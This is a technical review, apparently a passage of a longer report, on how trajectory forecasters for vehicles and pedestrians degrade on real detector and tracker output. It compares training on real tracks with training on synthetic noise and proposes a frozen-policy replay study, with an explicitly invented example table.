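The most convincing explanation is that detections are often missing altogether, and training can't replace them. This fits the two scores in the table. Training with VoxelNext's own tracks closed about half of the gap in minFDE but only 5% of the gap in average precision. LaPred's forecasts improved considerably for the vehicles it received, but average precision barely rose because it also counts the half of the vehicles that were missing from its input.

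Another reason they give is that errors on the training drives differ from those on the validation drives. Detectors train on the same drives as forecasters and usually do better on data they have trained on, so the forecaster would train on unusually clean tracks. As evidence, they cite a system that draws maps from camera images, which scored 94.7 on the training drives and 62.8 on the validation drives.

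For lidar tracks, the evidence is against this explanation. *PPT* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) measured how far tracks from several detectors deviated from the annotations on training and validation drives. On nuScenes, the average deviation was 0.402 m in training and 0.414 m in validation for CenterPoint, and 0.256 m and 0.250 m for BEVFusion, which combines lidar and cameras. The four Waymo systems it measured also showed almost no difference between training and validation. These figures cover only tracks within 2 m of a true agent, so detectors might still miss fewer objects on drives they have trained on. The explanation may also apply more strongly to camera-only systems, which the comparison didn't include.

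The remaining reason is that forecasters aren't designed to handle such errors. This is hard to assess from this experiment because it tested only LaPred, but later work with other designs provides some evidence.

A gain from finetuning does not necessarily mean that a forecaster has adapted to real errors. In the same paper's map tests, Xu and colleagues replaced LaPred's curated map with one drawn by software. Average precision fell from 0.760 to 0.302, and finetuning raised it to 0.499. But LaPred reached 0.460 after finetuning with no map at all, so most of the recovery probably came from learning to rely less on the map.

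### Larger gains from training on real tracks

Other studies found that training on real tracks helped far more. The table compares them with the VoxelNext result. The studies used different data and scores, so only the change within each row is meaningful.

| Study | Final error, trained on curated tracks | Final error, trained on real tracks | mAPf, curated | mAPf, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaPred on VoxelNext tracks, 6 s ahead | 2.91 m | 2.63 m | 0.317 | 0.339 |
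| Zhang and colleagues, 3 s ahead | 1.49 m | 1.19 m | – | – |
| Valeo4Cast, 3 s ahead | 3.24 m | 0.96 m | 0.433 | 0.630 |
| PPT, end-to-end test | 4.81 m | 1.43 m | 0.367 | 0.595 |

In the oldest of these studies, *Trajectory Forecasting from Detection with Uncertainty-Aware Motion Encoding*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2022) trained one forecaster on annotated nuScenes tracks and another on tracks built from CenterPoint detections, then tested both on detection-based tracks. Training on detection-based tracks reduced the final error by 20%, though this may overstate the usual benefit. nuScenes is annotated only twice per second, and the annotated tracks filled in the frames between, up to 20 per second. The first forecaster's training data therefore lacked the small jumps that every real track contains.

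Zhang and colleagues also changed the forecaster itself, which tests whether its design is the obstacle. Their network estimates how well each pair of successive detections matches, instead of relying on a tracker's output. It keeps up to ten candidates for an object's previous position, weights them by plausibility, and passes a measure of the uncertainty to the part that encodes motion. If a hatchback has two overlapping detections in one frame, the network can use both instead of having to choose one.

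These changes reduced the final error by about another 3% to 4%. The gain was similar with four detectors, although their errors differed:

| Detector | Final error without the changes | With the changes |
|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | 1.08 m | 1.05 m |
| FreeAnchor | 1.08 m | 1.04 m |
| SSN | 1.18 m | 1.14 m |
| PointPillars | 1.23 m | 1.19 m |

In this study, the choice of training tracks mattered much more than the design. The results were consistent across detectors, which is encouraging, but Zhang and colleagues don't say whether they retrained the forecaster for each one. If they did, the test shows that the method works with several detectors, but it doesn't show whether a forecaster trained on one detector's errors can handle another's. The scores also cover only detected vehicles, at a fixed recall of 60%.

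### Valeo4Cast

Xu, Zablocki and colleagues (2024) achieved a much larger gain with *Valeo4Cast*, their entry to the Argoverse 2 end-to-end forecasting challenge. Several of them had worked on the nuScenes comparison. Under the challenge rules, entrants receive sensor data instead of tracks, must detect objects of 26 classes, and forecast three seconds ahead (Argoverse, *AV2 2024 Unified Detection, Tracking, and Forecasting Challenge Announcement*, 2024). Only forecasts within 50 m of the vehicle count, and the score is an average over parked, straight-moving and turning objects.

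Valeo4Cast combined a lidar detector, a simple training-free tracker, and MTR, a standard forecaster. The team first trained MTR on more than 1,300 hours of curated tracks. Then they ran the detector and tracker on the training drives and matched each resulting track to the closest true object. They finetuned MTR to predict that object's true future from the imperfect track. Several tracks could match the same object, so duplicates also became training examples.

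Finetuning raised average precision on the validation drives from 43.3 to 63.0 out of 100. The system won with 63.82 on the test drives, 13 points ahead of the runner-up, even though the runner-up had better detection and tracking scores. After finetuning, the 1,300 hours of curated tracks made almost no difference, as a version that skipped them scored 62.9. The whole finetuning dataset holds only 4.2 hours of driving.

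This seems to contradict the nuScenes result, where finetuning on real tracks added at most 0.022. But finetuning taught MTR more than how to handle noise. MTR had been trained mainly on moving objects, so it tended to predict that parked ones would move. LaPred didn't have this problem, because the nuScenes test included only moving vehicles both before and after finetuning. Parked objects can't be the whole explanation, since average precision for turning and accelerating objects also doubled, from 33.6 to 67.5. The Valeo4Cast team acknowledges that finetuning adapted MTR to new types of trajectory as well as to inaccurate input. Finetuning MTR on curated tracks of the same objects would have separated these two effects.

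The detector's training may also have helped. To save effort, the team trained it on only 10% of the training data. If that tenth consisted of whole drives, most of the tracks used for finetuning came from drives the detector had not seen. Those tracks would have contained errors like the ones it made in the test, rather than being unusually clean.

### Learning from many imperfect trackers

*PPT* goes further and uses no human annotations in the first stage of training. The team ran nine detectors and simple trackers on the sensor data of nuScenes, Waymo and Argoverse 2, which produced 8.6 million tracks. A forecaster then learned to predict the later part of each track from the earlier part. Both parts contain errors, which the team deliberately did not smooth out. The same car can appear in several tracks, one for each detector that found it.

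The team used the Valeo4Cast pipeline on Argoverse 2 for the end-to-end test. A forecaster trained on annotated tracks scored 0.367, while one trained only on automatically generated tracks, with no true future positions, scored 0.595. The automatic tracks came from BEVFusion, the detector family that Valeo4Cast also uses, so the errors in training and testing were probably similar. As in Valeo4Cast, the automatic tracks may also have included objects or movements that were rare in the annotated set, so the noise in the training input may not be the only difference between the two forecasters.

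Other experiments in the paper suggest that variety in the training tracks helps. The team trained forecasters on 15,290 tracks from the same 100 Waymo scenes and changed only which detectors supplied them. With four detectors, the average forecast error was 0.273 m. Leaving out the most accurate detector raised it to 0.350 m, and leaving out even the least accurate raised it to 0.305 m. Smoothing the automatic tracks also removed some of the benefit. After finetuning on annotations, the average minFDE was 0.571 m with smoothing and 0.536 m without.

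These experiments tested the forecasters on curated tracks. They show that training on varied, realistic errors can help a forecaster on clean input, which is nearly the reverse of the question here. They don't show that training on the output of several detectors protects a forecaster against the errors of a new one, though the same data could be used to test that next.

These studies show that training on real tracks can work much better than training on curated ones. None of them included a forecaster trained on synthetic noise, so they can't show how much of that advantage a good imitation of real errors would have provided.

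### Newer systems

The trackers and forecasters in the nuScenes comparison date from 2023 or earlier, and no later study appears to have repeated it in full. In a 2025 survey, Wang and colleagues still wrote that the field needed a benchmark for forecasting under realistic conditions. Argoverse's end-to-end forecasting challenge came closest to providing one, but Argoverse appears to have published no winner after 2024.

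Much recent work has instead tried to remove the separate tracker by training detection and forecasting together, which exposes the forecaster to its own detector's errors throughout training. In 2023 this brought no clear advantage. When Xu and colleagues ran LaPred on tracks from UniAD, a jointly trained system, LaPred had a higher average precision than UniAD's own forecaster (0.123 against 0.094) but a worse minFDE (4.68 m against 3.81 m). ViP3D's forecaster did worse than both LaPred and AgentFormer on ViP3D's own tracks.

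Later joint systems forecast considerably better. Bencheikh Lehocine, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) note in *MASAR* that earlier camera systems forecast worse when they received noisy tracks explicitly. MASAR therefore has no tracker. For each vehicle it currently detects, it proposes several paths the vehicle might have taken, checks earlier camera images along each path, and keeps the path where the images best match the vehicle. Adding these reconstructed histories reduced minFDE by up to 6%. The best version of MASAR reached a minFDE of 0.72 m on nuScenes, compared with 0.93 m for *ForeSight* (2025), another joint system without conventional tracking.

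These errors are much smaller than those in the 2023 comparison, but the tests differ. The MASAR paper lists UniAD's error as 1.02 m, while Xu and colleagues measured 3.26 m with the same number of forecasts. Xu and colleagues counted only moving vehicles, whereas the usual evaluation of joint systems includes stationary ones. MASAR's results therefore show progress over UniAD, but they don't show that the gap between curated and real input has closed.

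*UFMF* (2026) lost very little accuracy when it received real perception output. It forecasts which cells of a grid around the vehicle will be occupied, without tracking individual objects. Replacing the true history with the output of a camera-based perception model lowered the overlap between forecast and true occupancy from 0.542 to 0.521, and from 0.450 to 0.427 for fast-moving objects. A grid has no object identities to confuse, and UFMF also uses radar, which may supply some of the motion information that a poor history lacks. But the test used only one perception model, and an overlap score isn't comparable with average precision for individual vehicles.

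Forecasters designed to handle tracking failures are also still commonly tested on synthetic errors. One of them, HiMAP, receives past detections without identities and works out each vehicle's history from where vehicles were on the map. In *HiMAP*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) deleted all the identities in Argoverse 2 and report a final error 11% lower than that of a conventional forecaster finetuned for the same condition. The positions were still curated, and no vehicles were missing. Identity errors were the least harmful kind in the nuScenes comparison, so the benefit on real tracks could be much smaller. It could also be larger where a missed detection breaks a track in two, because HiMAP could still use the earlier part. Running HiMAP on a real detector's output would settle the question.

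## Why did synthetic noise help pedestrian forecasters on real tracks?

The best evidence that training on synthetic noise can help on real tracks comes from pedestrians in surveillance video. In August 2026, Da Silva Martins and colleagues trained three pedestrian forecasters on annotated tracks with added noise and tested them on the output of a real tracker. The forecasters' average error was 24% to 59% lower than after training on clean tracks. In Xu and colleagues' driving experiment, training on shifted positions changed the final error by less than 10%, and on lidar tracks it slightly increased the error.

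Several differences between the two studies could explain why their results differ. Only the choice of score can be checked against published numbers, and it explains only part of the difference in results. The pedestrian study may also overstate the gain from synthetic noise, because its forecasters trained on clean data were probably at an extra disadvantage in the test.

### Five ways to train on the same videos

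The main tests used two sets of surveillance video, Oxford Town Centre and VIRAT. A detector found the pedestrians in each frame, and a tracker called BoT-SORT linked the detections using motion and appearance. Software then projected the bottom centre of each detection's bounding box onto the ground to get a position in metres. The forecasters trained on the first 80% of each video and were tested on tracks from the last 20%.

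The three forecasters, MART, VISTA and SingularTrajectory, have different designs. Each made 20 forecasts per pedestrian and was scored only on the best one. The table shows MART's errors in metres on BoT-SORT tracks after each kind of training.

| Training | Oxford minADE | Oxford minFDE | VIRAT minADE | VIRAT minFDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean tracks | 0.81 | 1.32 | 1.09 | 1.98 |
| Clean tracks, with a Kalman filter in the test | 0.76 | 1.20 | 0.79 | 1.48 |
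| The tracker's own output | 0.68 | 1.13 | 0.69 | 1.16 |
| Clean tracks with correlated noise | 0.58 | 0.89 | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| Correlated noise and a teacher | 0.51 | 0.77 | 0.43 | 0.70 |

SingularTrajectory's results fall in the same order on both datasets, but VISTA's don't, because training on tracker output helped VISTA less. On Oxford, VISTA had a higher minADE after this training than with the Kalman filter (0.91 against 0.69 m). On VIRAT, it did worse after this training than with the filter on both scores, and its minADE was even higher than after clean training (0.85 against 0.76 m). Noise training gave a lower minADE than the filter in five of the six comparisons and tied in the other. Salehi and colleagues also found that retraining worked better than filtering for vehicles, but they tested only on synthetic noise.

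These results show a gain under perception noise, which is what a developer wants. They don't show how much of the accuracy lost to that noise the training recovered, because the comparison doesn't report forecasting errors on clean test tracks. It also reports only one result per condition, but the gain is consistent across forecasters and videos, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

### How the method works

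The team measured a tracker's position errors on the training videos and estimated how often errors of each size occurred. For each pedestrian in training, they drew an error scale from this distribution, so some tracks stayed almost clean and others became very noisy. They used this scale to set the strength of an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process, the correlated noise described earlier, in which each error partly persists into the next frame.

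Next, they gave the forecaster an estimate of how reliable each position is. A tracker often has several detections that could belong to the same person. The method gives detection $k$ a weight $w_k$, which is larger the better the detection matches the track, and combines the candidates into one mean position $\mu$ and one covariance:

$$\Sigma = \sum_k w_k \Sigma_k + \sum_k w_k (\mu_k - \mu)(\mu_k - \mu)^\top$$

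The first sum is the uncertainty about where each detected person stands, and the second measures how far apart the candidates are. For example, if two equally plausible detections are 1 m apart, the second sum alone gives a standard deviation of 0.5 m along the line between them.

Da Silva Martins and colleagues set the standard deviation in $\Sigma_k$ to the size of the box divided by the square root of the detector's confidence. They present this as a rough cue, not a calibrated estimate. A box 0.5 m wide gets a standard deviation of 0.56 m at a confidence of 0.8 and 1.12 m at 0.2. The forecaster receives the mean position, a standard deviation in each direction and the correlation between the two directions. Its output has the same form, so it also estimates how uncertain each forecast is.

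The last step is distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs. A teacher model trains on clean tracks and is then frozen. The student receives a noisy version of the same history and learns to predict both the true future and the teacher's forecast. For the second task it minimizes

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_t \left( \log|\Sigma^S_t| + (\mu^T_t - \mu^S_t)^\top (\Sigma^S_t)^{-1} (\mu^T_t - \mu^S_t) \right)$$

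where $\mu^T_t$ is the teacher's mean forecast for step $t$, and $\mu^S_t$ and $\Sigma^S_t$ are the student's mean and covariance. The teacher's covariance doesn't appear. With a clean history the teacher can be fairly certain where someone is going, and a student with a poor history should be less certain.

The student did better when it learned only the teacher's mean. Its minADE on VIRAT was then 0.43 m for MART, 0.52 m for VISTA and 0.43 m for SingularTrajectory. When the student also had to match the teacher's uncertainty, the errors were 0.56, 0.58 and 0.52 m, almost the same as for noise training without a teacher (0.55, 0.58 and 0.51 m).

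The full method also made the stated uncertainty more accurate. VISTA's predicted regions should have contained pedestrians' true positions 95% of the time. On Oxford, they did so only 26% of the time after clean training, and 86% after distillation. The regions had to grow about tenfold to achieve this, from 0.84 to 8.03 m². MART's coverage rose from 83% to 97.5% while its regions became slightly smaller.

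### Did the noise need to be realistic?

The team also trained the forecasters with ordinary Gaussian noise to test whether the correlation between frames mattered. The table gives minADE and minFDE on Oxford in metres.

| Training noise | MART | VISTA | SingularTrajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 / 1.33 | 1.56 / 1.76 | 0.91 / 1.46 |
| Gaussian | 0.60 / 0.94 | 0.92 / 1.13 | 0.70 / 1.15 |
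| Correlated | 0.58 / 0.89 | 0.64 / 0.65 | 0.60 / 1.02 |

The paper doesn't state which tracks it used to test these versions, and the result would mean much less if they were synthetic. They were almost certainly BoT-SORT tracks, because the bottom row is identical to the results for correlated noise in the main comparison and the top row is within 0.02 m of the results for clean training.

On that reading, even Gaussian noise helped considerably on real tracks. Measured by minADE, it gave 90% of the benefit of correlated noise for MART and about 70% for the other two forecasters. Correlating the noise improved the results further, but correlation can't be the main reason noise training worked here and hardly worked in driving.

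Correlated noise may also have helped more partly because it was larger. With the study's settings, and one frame as the unit of time, the standard deviation of the Ornstein-Uhlenbeck errors eventually reaches 1.9 times that of the random term added at each frame. If the Gaussian version used the same scale without correcting for this, its noise was only about half as strong. A fair test would use the same overall noise size for both.

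The covariance inputs may also confound the result for the clean-trained baseline. All five versions of each forecaster received a covariance with every position. For clean tracks, the paper describes a small fixed value for the teacher, such as a standard deviation of 0.1 m. If the clean-trained baseline used the same value, it trained only on a constant covariance. In the test, it then received standard deviations at least as large as a pedestrian's box, several times the training value. Some of its loss could come from this change in covariance rather than from the position errors.

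Adding covariances to both input and output improved the noise-trained VISTA's minADE on Oxford from 0.72 m to 0.64 m. Even without them, it did far better than the clean-trained version, which had a minADE of 1.57 m. But the 59% improvement for VISTA probably overstates what noise training does for an ordinary forecaster. Confirming this would require a clean-trained forecaster that receives only positions, and that comparison is missing.

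### Why did noise work better than the tracker's own errors?

In all six comparisons, forecasters trained on artificial noise did better than those trained on the tracker's real output, by 15% to 32% in minADE. This is surprising, because the real output came from the same tracker as the test tracks. In driving, real tracks had been the better training data.

Da Silva Martins and colleagues suggest that a forecaster trained on one tracker's output may overfit to that tracker's artifacts. But the test used the same tracker, so overfitting to the particular mistakes in the training video is more likely. The tracker produces one fixed noisy version of each track, while artificial noise can give the same track a different error every time the forecaster trains on it. In the PPT driving experiments, forecasters did better after training on the output of more detectors, which also suggests that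 variety helps.

Errors in real tracks can also mislead a forecaster during training. If the training futures also came from the tracker, an identity switch could have replaced a pedestrian's true future with someone else's path. Valeo4Cast avoided this in driving by pairing each imperfect history with the true future from the annotations. None of these explanations has been tested.

### Most other pedestrian tests still use synthetic errors

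*NATRA* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) puts a network in front of the forecaster to clean up the tracks. The network learns to produce histories that carry as much information as possible about the true future and as little as possible about the noisy input. It also learns to fill in positions hidden during training, which keeps it from destroying the shape of the track. With Gaussian noise of 0.4 m on ETH/UCY, a standard set of pedestrian tracks filmed from above, the network reduced the average error of the EqMotion forecaster from 0.42 to 0.35 m. Both versions of EqMotion, with and without the network, had trained on the same noise they were tested on.

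Li and colleagues also tested NATRA on "real-world" noise. They fitted a smooth cubic curve to every observed track and kept the 10% of tracks that deviated most from their curves. On the ETH/UCY tracks in this selection, NATRA reduced the average error of another forecaster, GraphTern, from 0.48 to 0.42 m. But people who stop suddenly or step around a bicycle also deviate from a smooth curve, so the selection includes unusual movement as well as bad measurements. In addition, no detector or tracker produced the input.

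Da Silva Martins and colleagues tested the idea better by rebuilding NATRA from its description and running it on BoT-SORT tracks. With NATRA, minADE on Oxford was 0.66 m for VISTA, 0.63 m for MART and 0.65 m for SingularTrajectory. These results were much better than with clean training but slightly worse than with simply adding correlated noise. The original code isn't public, so the official version might do better.

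*RealTraj* (2026) avoids tracking errors by giving its forecaster detections without identities. It trains the forecaster first on synthetic data from a crowd simulator, then on a small amount of real data. During the synthetic stage, the forecaster learns to restore hidden or shifted positions and to identify which detections belong to the same person.

The restoration tasks made the forecaster more robust on JRDB, a dataset recorded by a robot among pedestrians. The tasks lowered the average error from 0.51 to 0.42 m when some detections were missing, and from 0.54 to 0.43 m when some were shifted. The gain therefore carried over from simulated crowds to real people's movements. But these detection errors were artificial, made by deleting annotated positions or adding Gaussian noise to them, so the result doesn't show that the gain carries over to a real detector.

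Another approach adds the noise when the forecaster is in use. Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Human Trajectory Prediction*, made 100 noisy copies of each input track, ran the forecaster on all of them and took the median forecast. They could then calculate a region that the forecast cannot leave as long as the input error stays below a limit. EqMotion's final error rose only slightly, from 1.12 to 1.14 m, but could reach 2.07 m with the worst permitted input error.

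The limit was 0.1 m for all nine past positions combined, or about 3 cm per position if the errors are equal. Real trackers make much larger errors, so the guarantee wouldn't apply to most of their output. Bahari and colleagues show one nuScenes scene with real detections in which the forecast stayed within the calculated region, but they report no scores for forecasts from real detections.

### Tests with a robot's own sensors

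A robot in a crowd has a much worse view than a fixed surveillance camera looking down on the scene, because the nearest person can hide everyone behind them. *EgoTraj-Bench* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built from recordings in which a moving robot and overhead cameras filmed the same people. A detector and the BoT-SORT tracker produced the histories from the robot's video, and the overhead cameras supplied the true futures. On average, 37% of the observations in a history were unusable, and the histories were off by 0.66 m.

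They tested six forecasters on this benchmark and on an older one that simulates a pedestrian's view. The older benchmark uses a simulator to turn overhead tracks into first-person video, so hidden people and tracking errors come from the simulated images instead of a noise formula. The table gives minADE in metres and, for five of the forecasters, also includes results with a correction module that fills in missing positions.

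| Forecaster | Simulated view | With correction | Robot's camera | With correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiFlow | 0.60 | – | 0.19 | – |
| MoFlow | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| TUTR | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| SGNet | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| AC-VRNN | 1.49 | 1.30 | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| VRNN | 1.51 | 1.31 | 0.76 | 0.68 |

The two rankings nearly agree, with a Spearman correlation of 0.89, and the forecasters that changed rank were only 0.02 m apart in the simulated test. The simulated test would therefore have been useful for choosing a forecaster for the robot, but not for estimating the size of the error, which was about two to three times as large in the simulated test. The two benchmarks also show different people in different places. Without scores on clean histories, the agreement may only mean that some forecasters are better in general.

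The correction module gives a rough test of whether a gain carries over from simulated errors to real ones. It helped three forecasters in both tests and made MoFlow worse in both. It lowered SGNet's error by 18% in the simulated test but raised it by 9% with the robot's camera. The models appear to have been trained separately on each benchmark, so these results show whether a method works on both kinds of input, but not whether a forecaster trained on simulated errors can handle real ones.

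Liu and colleagues kept only people with at least three usable observations in the 3.2-second history. Saadatnejad, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *JRDB-Traj*, instead count people whom the robot missed. Their benchmark uses a lidar detector and a tracker on the JRDB robot recordings, and they score the whole system with the end-to-end forecasting error. If there are $n$ true paths and the system forecasts $m$ paths, with $m \le n$, the error is

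$$\text{EFE} = \frac{1}{n}\left(\min_\pi \sum_{i=1}^{m} d(X_i, Y_{\pi(i)}) + c\,(n-m)\right)$$

where $d$ is the average distance between forecast $X_i$ and the true path $Y_{\pi(i)}$ paired with it, $\pi$ runs over all possible pairings, and $c$ is 5 m. Each missed person therefore costs 5 m, and so does each invented person when there are more forecasts than people.

By this measure, a learned forecaster called Social-LSTM had an error of 2.65 m, only 11% lower than the 2.98 m from assuming that everyone stands still. The difference may be small partly because a forecaster can't reduce the penalty for missed people. Saadatnejad and colleagues didn't train a version on synthetic noise, although their benchmark would be a good place to test one.

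### Why did driving turn out differently?

The table compares the pedestrian study with the experiment in which Xu and colleagues trained the forecaster LaPred on shifted positions.

| | Pedestrians | Driving |
|---|---|---|
| Training noise | scaled to a tracker's measured errors | 30% of past positions shifted by up to 2 m |
| Sensors | surveillance cameras | cameras or lidar on a moving car |
| Missed agents | not part of the comparison | 51% to 69% of objects |
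| Scores | distance for tracked agents | distance and average precision |
| Change in minFDE | 30% to 63% lower | between 9% lower and 2% higher |

A score that counts undetected agents can hide a gain in forecast accuracy. On Oxford, noise training reduced MART's average error from 0.81 to 0.58 m, or 28%. Suppose those were the average errors for two pedestrians that a tracker found, and that it missed a third. With a penalty of 5 m for the missed pedestrian, the end-to-end error, averaged over all three, would fall from 2.21 to 2.05 m, or 7%. Average precision in the driving study likewise changed very little, since it counts the vehicles that the detector never found.

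However, Xu and colleagues also reported distance scores, and the contrast is still large on those (bottom row). The choice of score therefore explains why average precision hardly moved in driving, but not why the forecasts for detected vehicles improved so little.

The most natural explanation for the rest is that the noise was fitted to the tracker, and some indirect evidence supports this. In driving, the shifts helped only on the camera tracks, where they were probably closer in size to the real errors. But nobody has trained the same forecaster with fitted and with guessed noise and compared the results on the same real tracks. The pedestrian experiment varied how correlated the noise was, which is separate from whether it was fitted. Fitting was also unusually easy there, because the training and test tracks came from the same videos. A camera that misplaces people near a particular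 shop window in the first 80% of a video will probably do the same in the last 20%.

Excluding missing observations may affect distance scores too. Da Silva Martins and colleagues designed their method for position errors and uncertain matches, and its training noise imitates position errors. They state that it doesn't handle missing observations or recover from completed identity switches. Real vehicle histories also have gaps and late starts, and training on shifted positions doesn't prepare a forecaster for those. No study has compared noise training on complete and incomplete real tracks, so it is unknown how much the gaps and late starts reduced the gain in driving.

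A more speculative explanation is that the cameras were fixed. When the camera is on a moving car or robot, every error in the vehicle's estimated motion also shifts the estimated positions of surrounding agents, and the view of each agent keeps changing. The robot benchmark of Liu and colleagues has both problems, so a forecaster trained with fitted noise could be tested on it. If most of the gain disappeared there, the moving camera would be a likely cause.

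Training with synthetic noise may also help pedestrian forecasters more because position errors are larger relative to how far pedestrians move. Someone walking at 1 m/s covers 0.4 m between observations 0.4 seconds apart, so a position error of 0.4 m is as large as the movement. A car at 10 m/s covers 5 m between nuScenes annotations, and the same error is 8% of that. If position errors cause a larger share of the forecast error for pedestrians, training against them can reduce that error more. This too is conjecture. If it is right, gains should be larger for slow vehicles than for fast ones, which researchers could check by splitting existing driving results by speed.

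Finally, an average over all scenes can hide large gains in a few of them. *Whose Track Is It Anyway?* (Weng et al., 2022) presents a forecaster for self-driving cars that uses detections and their affinities instead of finished tracks. Affinities are scores for how likely two detections are to show the same object. In difficult scenes where the tracker had made mistakes, this reduced the forecasting error by up to 88.6% compared with using finished tracks. The improvement came from changing the input, not from synthetic noise, and the figure applies only to scenes chosen for their tracking errors. Xu and colleagues averaged over all their test drives, so noise training could have helped more in the scenes with the worst tracks than their average suggests.

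## What would a replay study with a frozen policy need?

Nobody has properly tested the possible reasons why synthetic noise helped pedestrian forecasters more than driving ones, because the existing studies differ in several ways at once. A replay study with a frozen policy changes only one thing. It runs a finished forecaster on the same recordings several times and exchanges only the input tracks, while the agents, the map and the true futures stay the same. (It can't show how the vehicle's own braking would have changed what its sensors recorded next, which takes a closed-loop test.)

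The protocol in this section is a proposal. Most of its parts come from published studies, and the rest are meant to avoid problems in those studies.

### Freezing the policy

*Training Trajectory Predictors Without Ground-Truth Data* (2025) did not use a frozen policy. It trained separate forecasters on automatically estimated tracks, annotated tracks and smoothed annotated tracks, mostly from KITTI, an older driving dataset. The forecaster trained and tested on estimated tracks had the lowest error on all but one of the KITTI recordings. Since the training data and the test input changed together, the result could mean that estimated tracks are better to learn from, or only that they are smoother and easier to extrapolate.

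The study has to freeze the policy's weights and its settings, which include the length of the history, how the software fills gaps, the number of forecasts per agent and the minimum detection confidence. The confidence threshold alone can change a result, and studies set it differently. Hanselmann and colleagues ignored detections below 0.2, while Kaul and colleagues kept everything from 0.1. The minimum history also matters. Saadatnejad and colleagues forecast an agent's motion only if the tracker had supplied its last two positions.

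The researchers should fix all of these settings and publish them with a checksum of the weights before running any policy on real tracks from the test drives. They can use real tracks from other drives before then, and need some to fit the noise. They should also switch off any part of the network that adapts to its input during use, such as normalization layers that recompute their statistics for each batch.

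Measuring a gain from noise training requires pairs of policies that differ only in their training tracks. Salehi and colleagues changed only the data when they retrained their forecasters, keeping the same architectures, loss functions and training settings. If the noise-trained policy gets extra training, its counterpart needs the same amount on clean tracks. The LaPred experiment didn't include this control.

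Each version also needs several training runs, because two runs on the same data give slightly different networks. Suppose the minFDE varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1 m. The difference between single runs of two versions then has a standard deviation of 0.14 m, even if the versions are equally good on average. Comparing averages over five runs of each version reduces this to 0.06 m.

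### Five inputs from the same recordings

Every policy runs on the same agents at the same moments with each of these inputs:

| Input | Contents | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Curated tracks | annotated positions and identities | the usual benchmark |
| Format control | the same tracks, converted to the tracker's data format | cost of the format alone |
| Independent noise | format control plus new random errors in each frame, as large as the tracker's | the usual robustness test, at a realistic size |
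| Structured noise | errors of the same size that persist over time, then missing agents as well | which property of real errors matters |
| Real tracks | output of a detector and tracker | perception noise |

The study needs the format control because curated and real tracks can differ for reasons other than perception errors. Fong, Liong and colleagues (2025) explain in *nuScenes Revisited* that annotators interpolated some boxes to save time, which would make those stretches smoother than real motion. The KITTI comparison found the opposite problem, unnatural oscillations in the raw annotated tracks. Xu and colleagues filled incomplete histories in their curated input by interpolation, which added 155 positions that their tracking score counted as false detections.

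To build the control, researchers convert the annotated boxes to the tracker's output format, with the same frame rate, coordinates and object classes. They keep the true identities but recompute speeds from past frames only. A dataset that computes an object's speed from both earlier and later frames gives the forecaster a little information about the future, which no tracker on a moving car has.

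Xu and colleagues ran a related control that used true positions but took identities from a real tracker. This control is a useful extra input because it isolates identity errors, but it can't replace the format control, which should contain no errors.

### Fitting the noise

Researchers can measure the tracker's errors on a set of calibration drives by matching its output to the true objects and subtracting the true positions, speeds and headings. They then compute the standard deviation $s$ of the errors for each quantity and each class of object. To simulate independent noise, they draw a new error in every frame from a normal distribution with this standard deviation.

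Hanselmann and colleagues used a similar model as their simplest imitation of a detector. They fitted one normal distribution per class to the errors in all the box measurements and dropped objects at each class's measured miss rate. In the replay study, the independent noise should not drop objects, so that agents go missing only under the structured noise.

Unless the synthetic noise is fitted to the real errors, a policy could pass the synthetic test and fail on real tracks merely because the real errors were larger. For example, Salehi and colleagues used sensor noise that was much smaller than the position errors of real trackers.

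For persistent errors, the noise can follow the Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process described earlier, written as

$$e_{t+1} = \rho\,e_t + s\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\;\xi_t$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between successive errors, $\xi_t$ is a standard normal draw and the first error has standard deviation $s$. The factor $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ keeps the overall size at $s$ whatever the correlation. With $s = 0.3$ m and $\rho = 0.9$, the random push in each frame has a standard deviation of only 0.13 m. Persistent and independent noise are then equally large, which may not have been true in the comparison by Da Silva Martins and colleagues.

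With a single $\rho$, the correlation between errors may still decay too fast. At ten frames a second, a correlation of 0.9 between consecutive frames falls to 0.35 after one second. If the tracker's errors still have a correlation of 0.7 after a second, the noise also needs a constant offset for each track, like the error from a misjudged vehicle length.

Missing agents need at least two measured numbers, the share of frames missed, $m$, and the average length of a gap, $L$ frames. In the two-state model described earlier, the probability of another miss after a miss is $1 - 1/L$, and the probability of a miss after a detection is

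$$\frac{m}{(1-m)\,L}$$

If 30% of frames are missed and the average gap is six frames, a missed agent has an 83% chance of being missed again in the next frame, and a detected agent has a 7% chance of being missed. Both probabilities should depend on distance and occlusion, or the simulation will delete a car directly ahead as often as one half hidden behind a hedge. The simulation should also follow the tracker's own rule for ending tracks, so that an agent returns from a long gap with a new identity and no history.

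Researchers should check the fit on held-out drives. Two nuScenes tracking measures suit this check: the time before a tracker first finds an object and the longest gap in the object's track.

The study would also need to check whether the synthetic noise affects the policy the way real errors do. Hanselmann and colleagues ran their planner on real detections from DETR3D and on imitations of them. The planned path was on average 1.23 m from the human driver's path with real detections and 1.22 m with imitated ones. A clear difference would have shown that the imitation was missing something, though similar averages don't prove that it is right in every scene.

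### How to read the results

The table gives invented minFDE values in metres for two versions of one forecaster. It splits the structured noise into two steps because a single combined test couldn't separate the effect of persistence from that of missing agents.

| Input | Trained on clean tracks | Trained with independent noise |
|---|---|---|
| Curated tracks | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Format control | 2.2 | 2.2 |
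| Independent noise | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| Persistent noise | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| Persistent noise and missing agents | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| Real tracks | 3.0 | 2.9 |

The data format accounts for 0.2 m of the 1.0 m that the clean-trained version loses on real tracks. The format control is therefore a better reference than the curated tracks for calculating how much of the gap training with noise closes. It closes 80% of the gap under independent noise, but only about 13% on real tracks.

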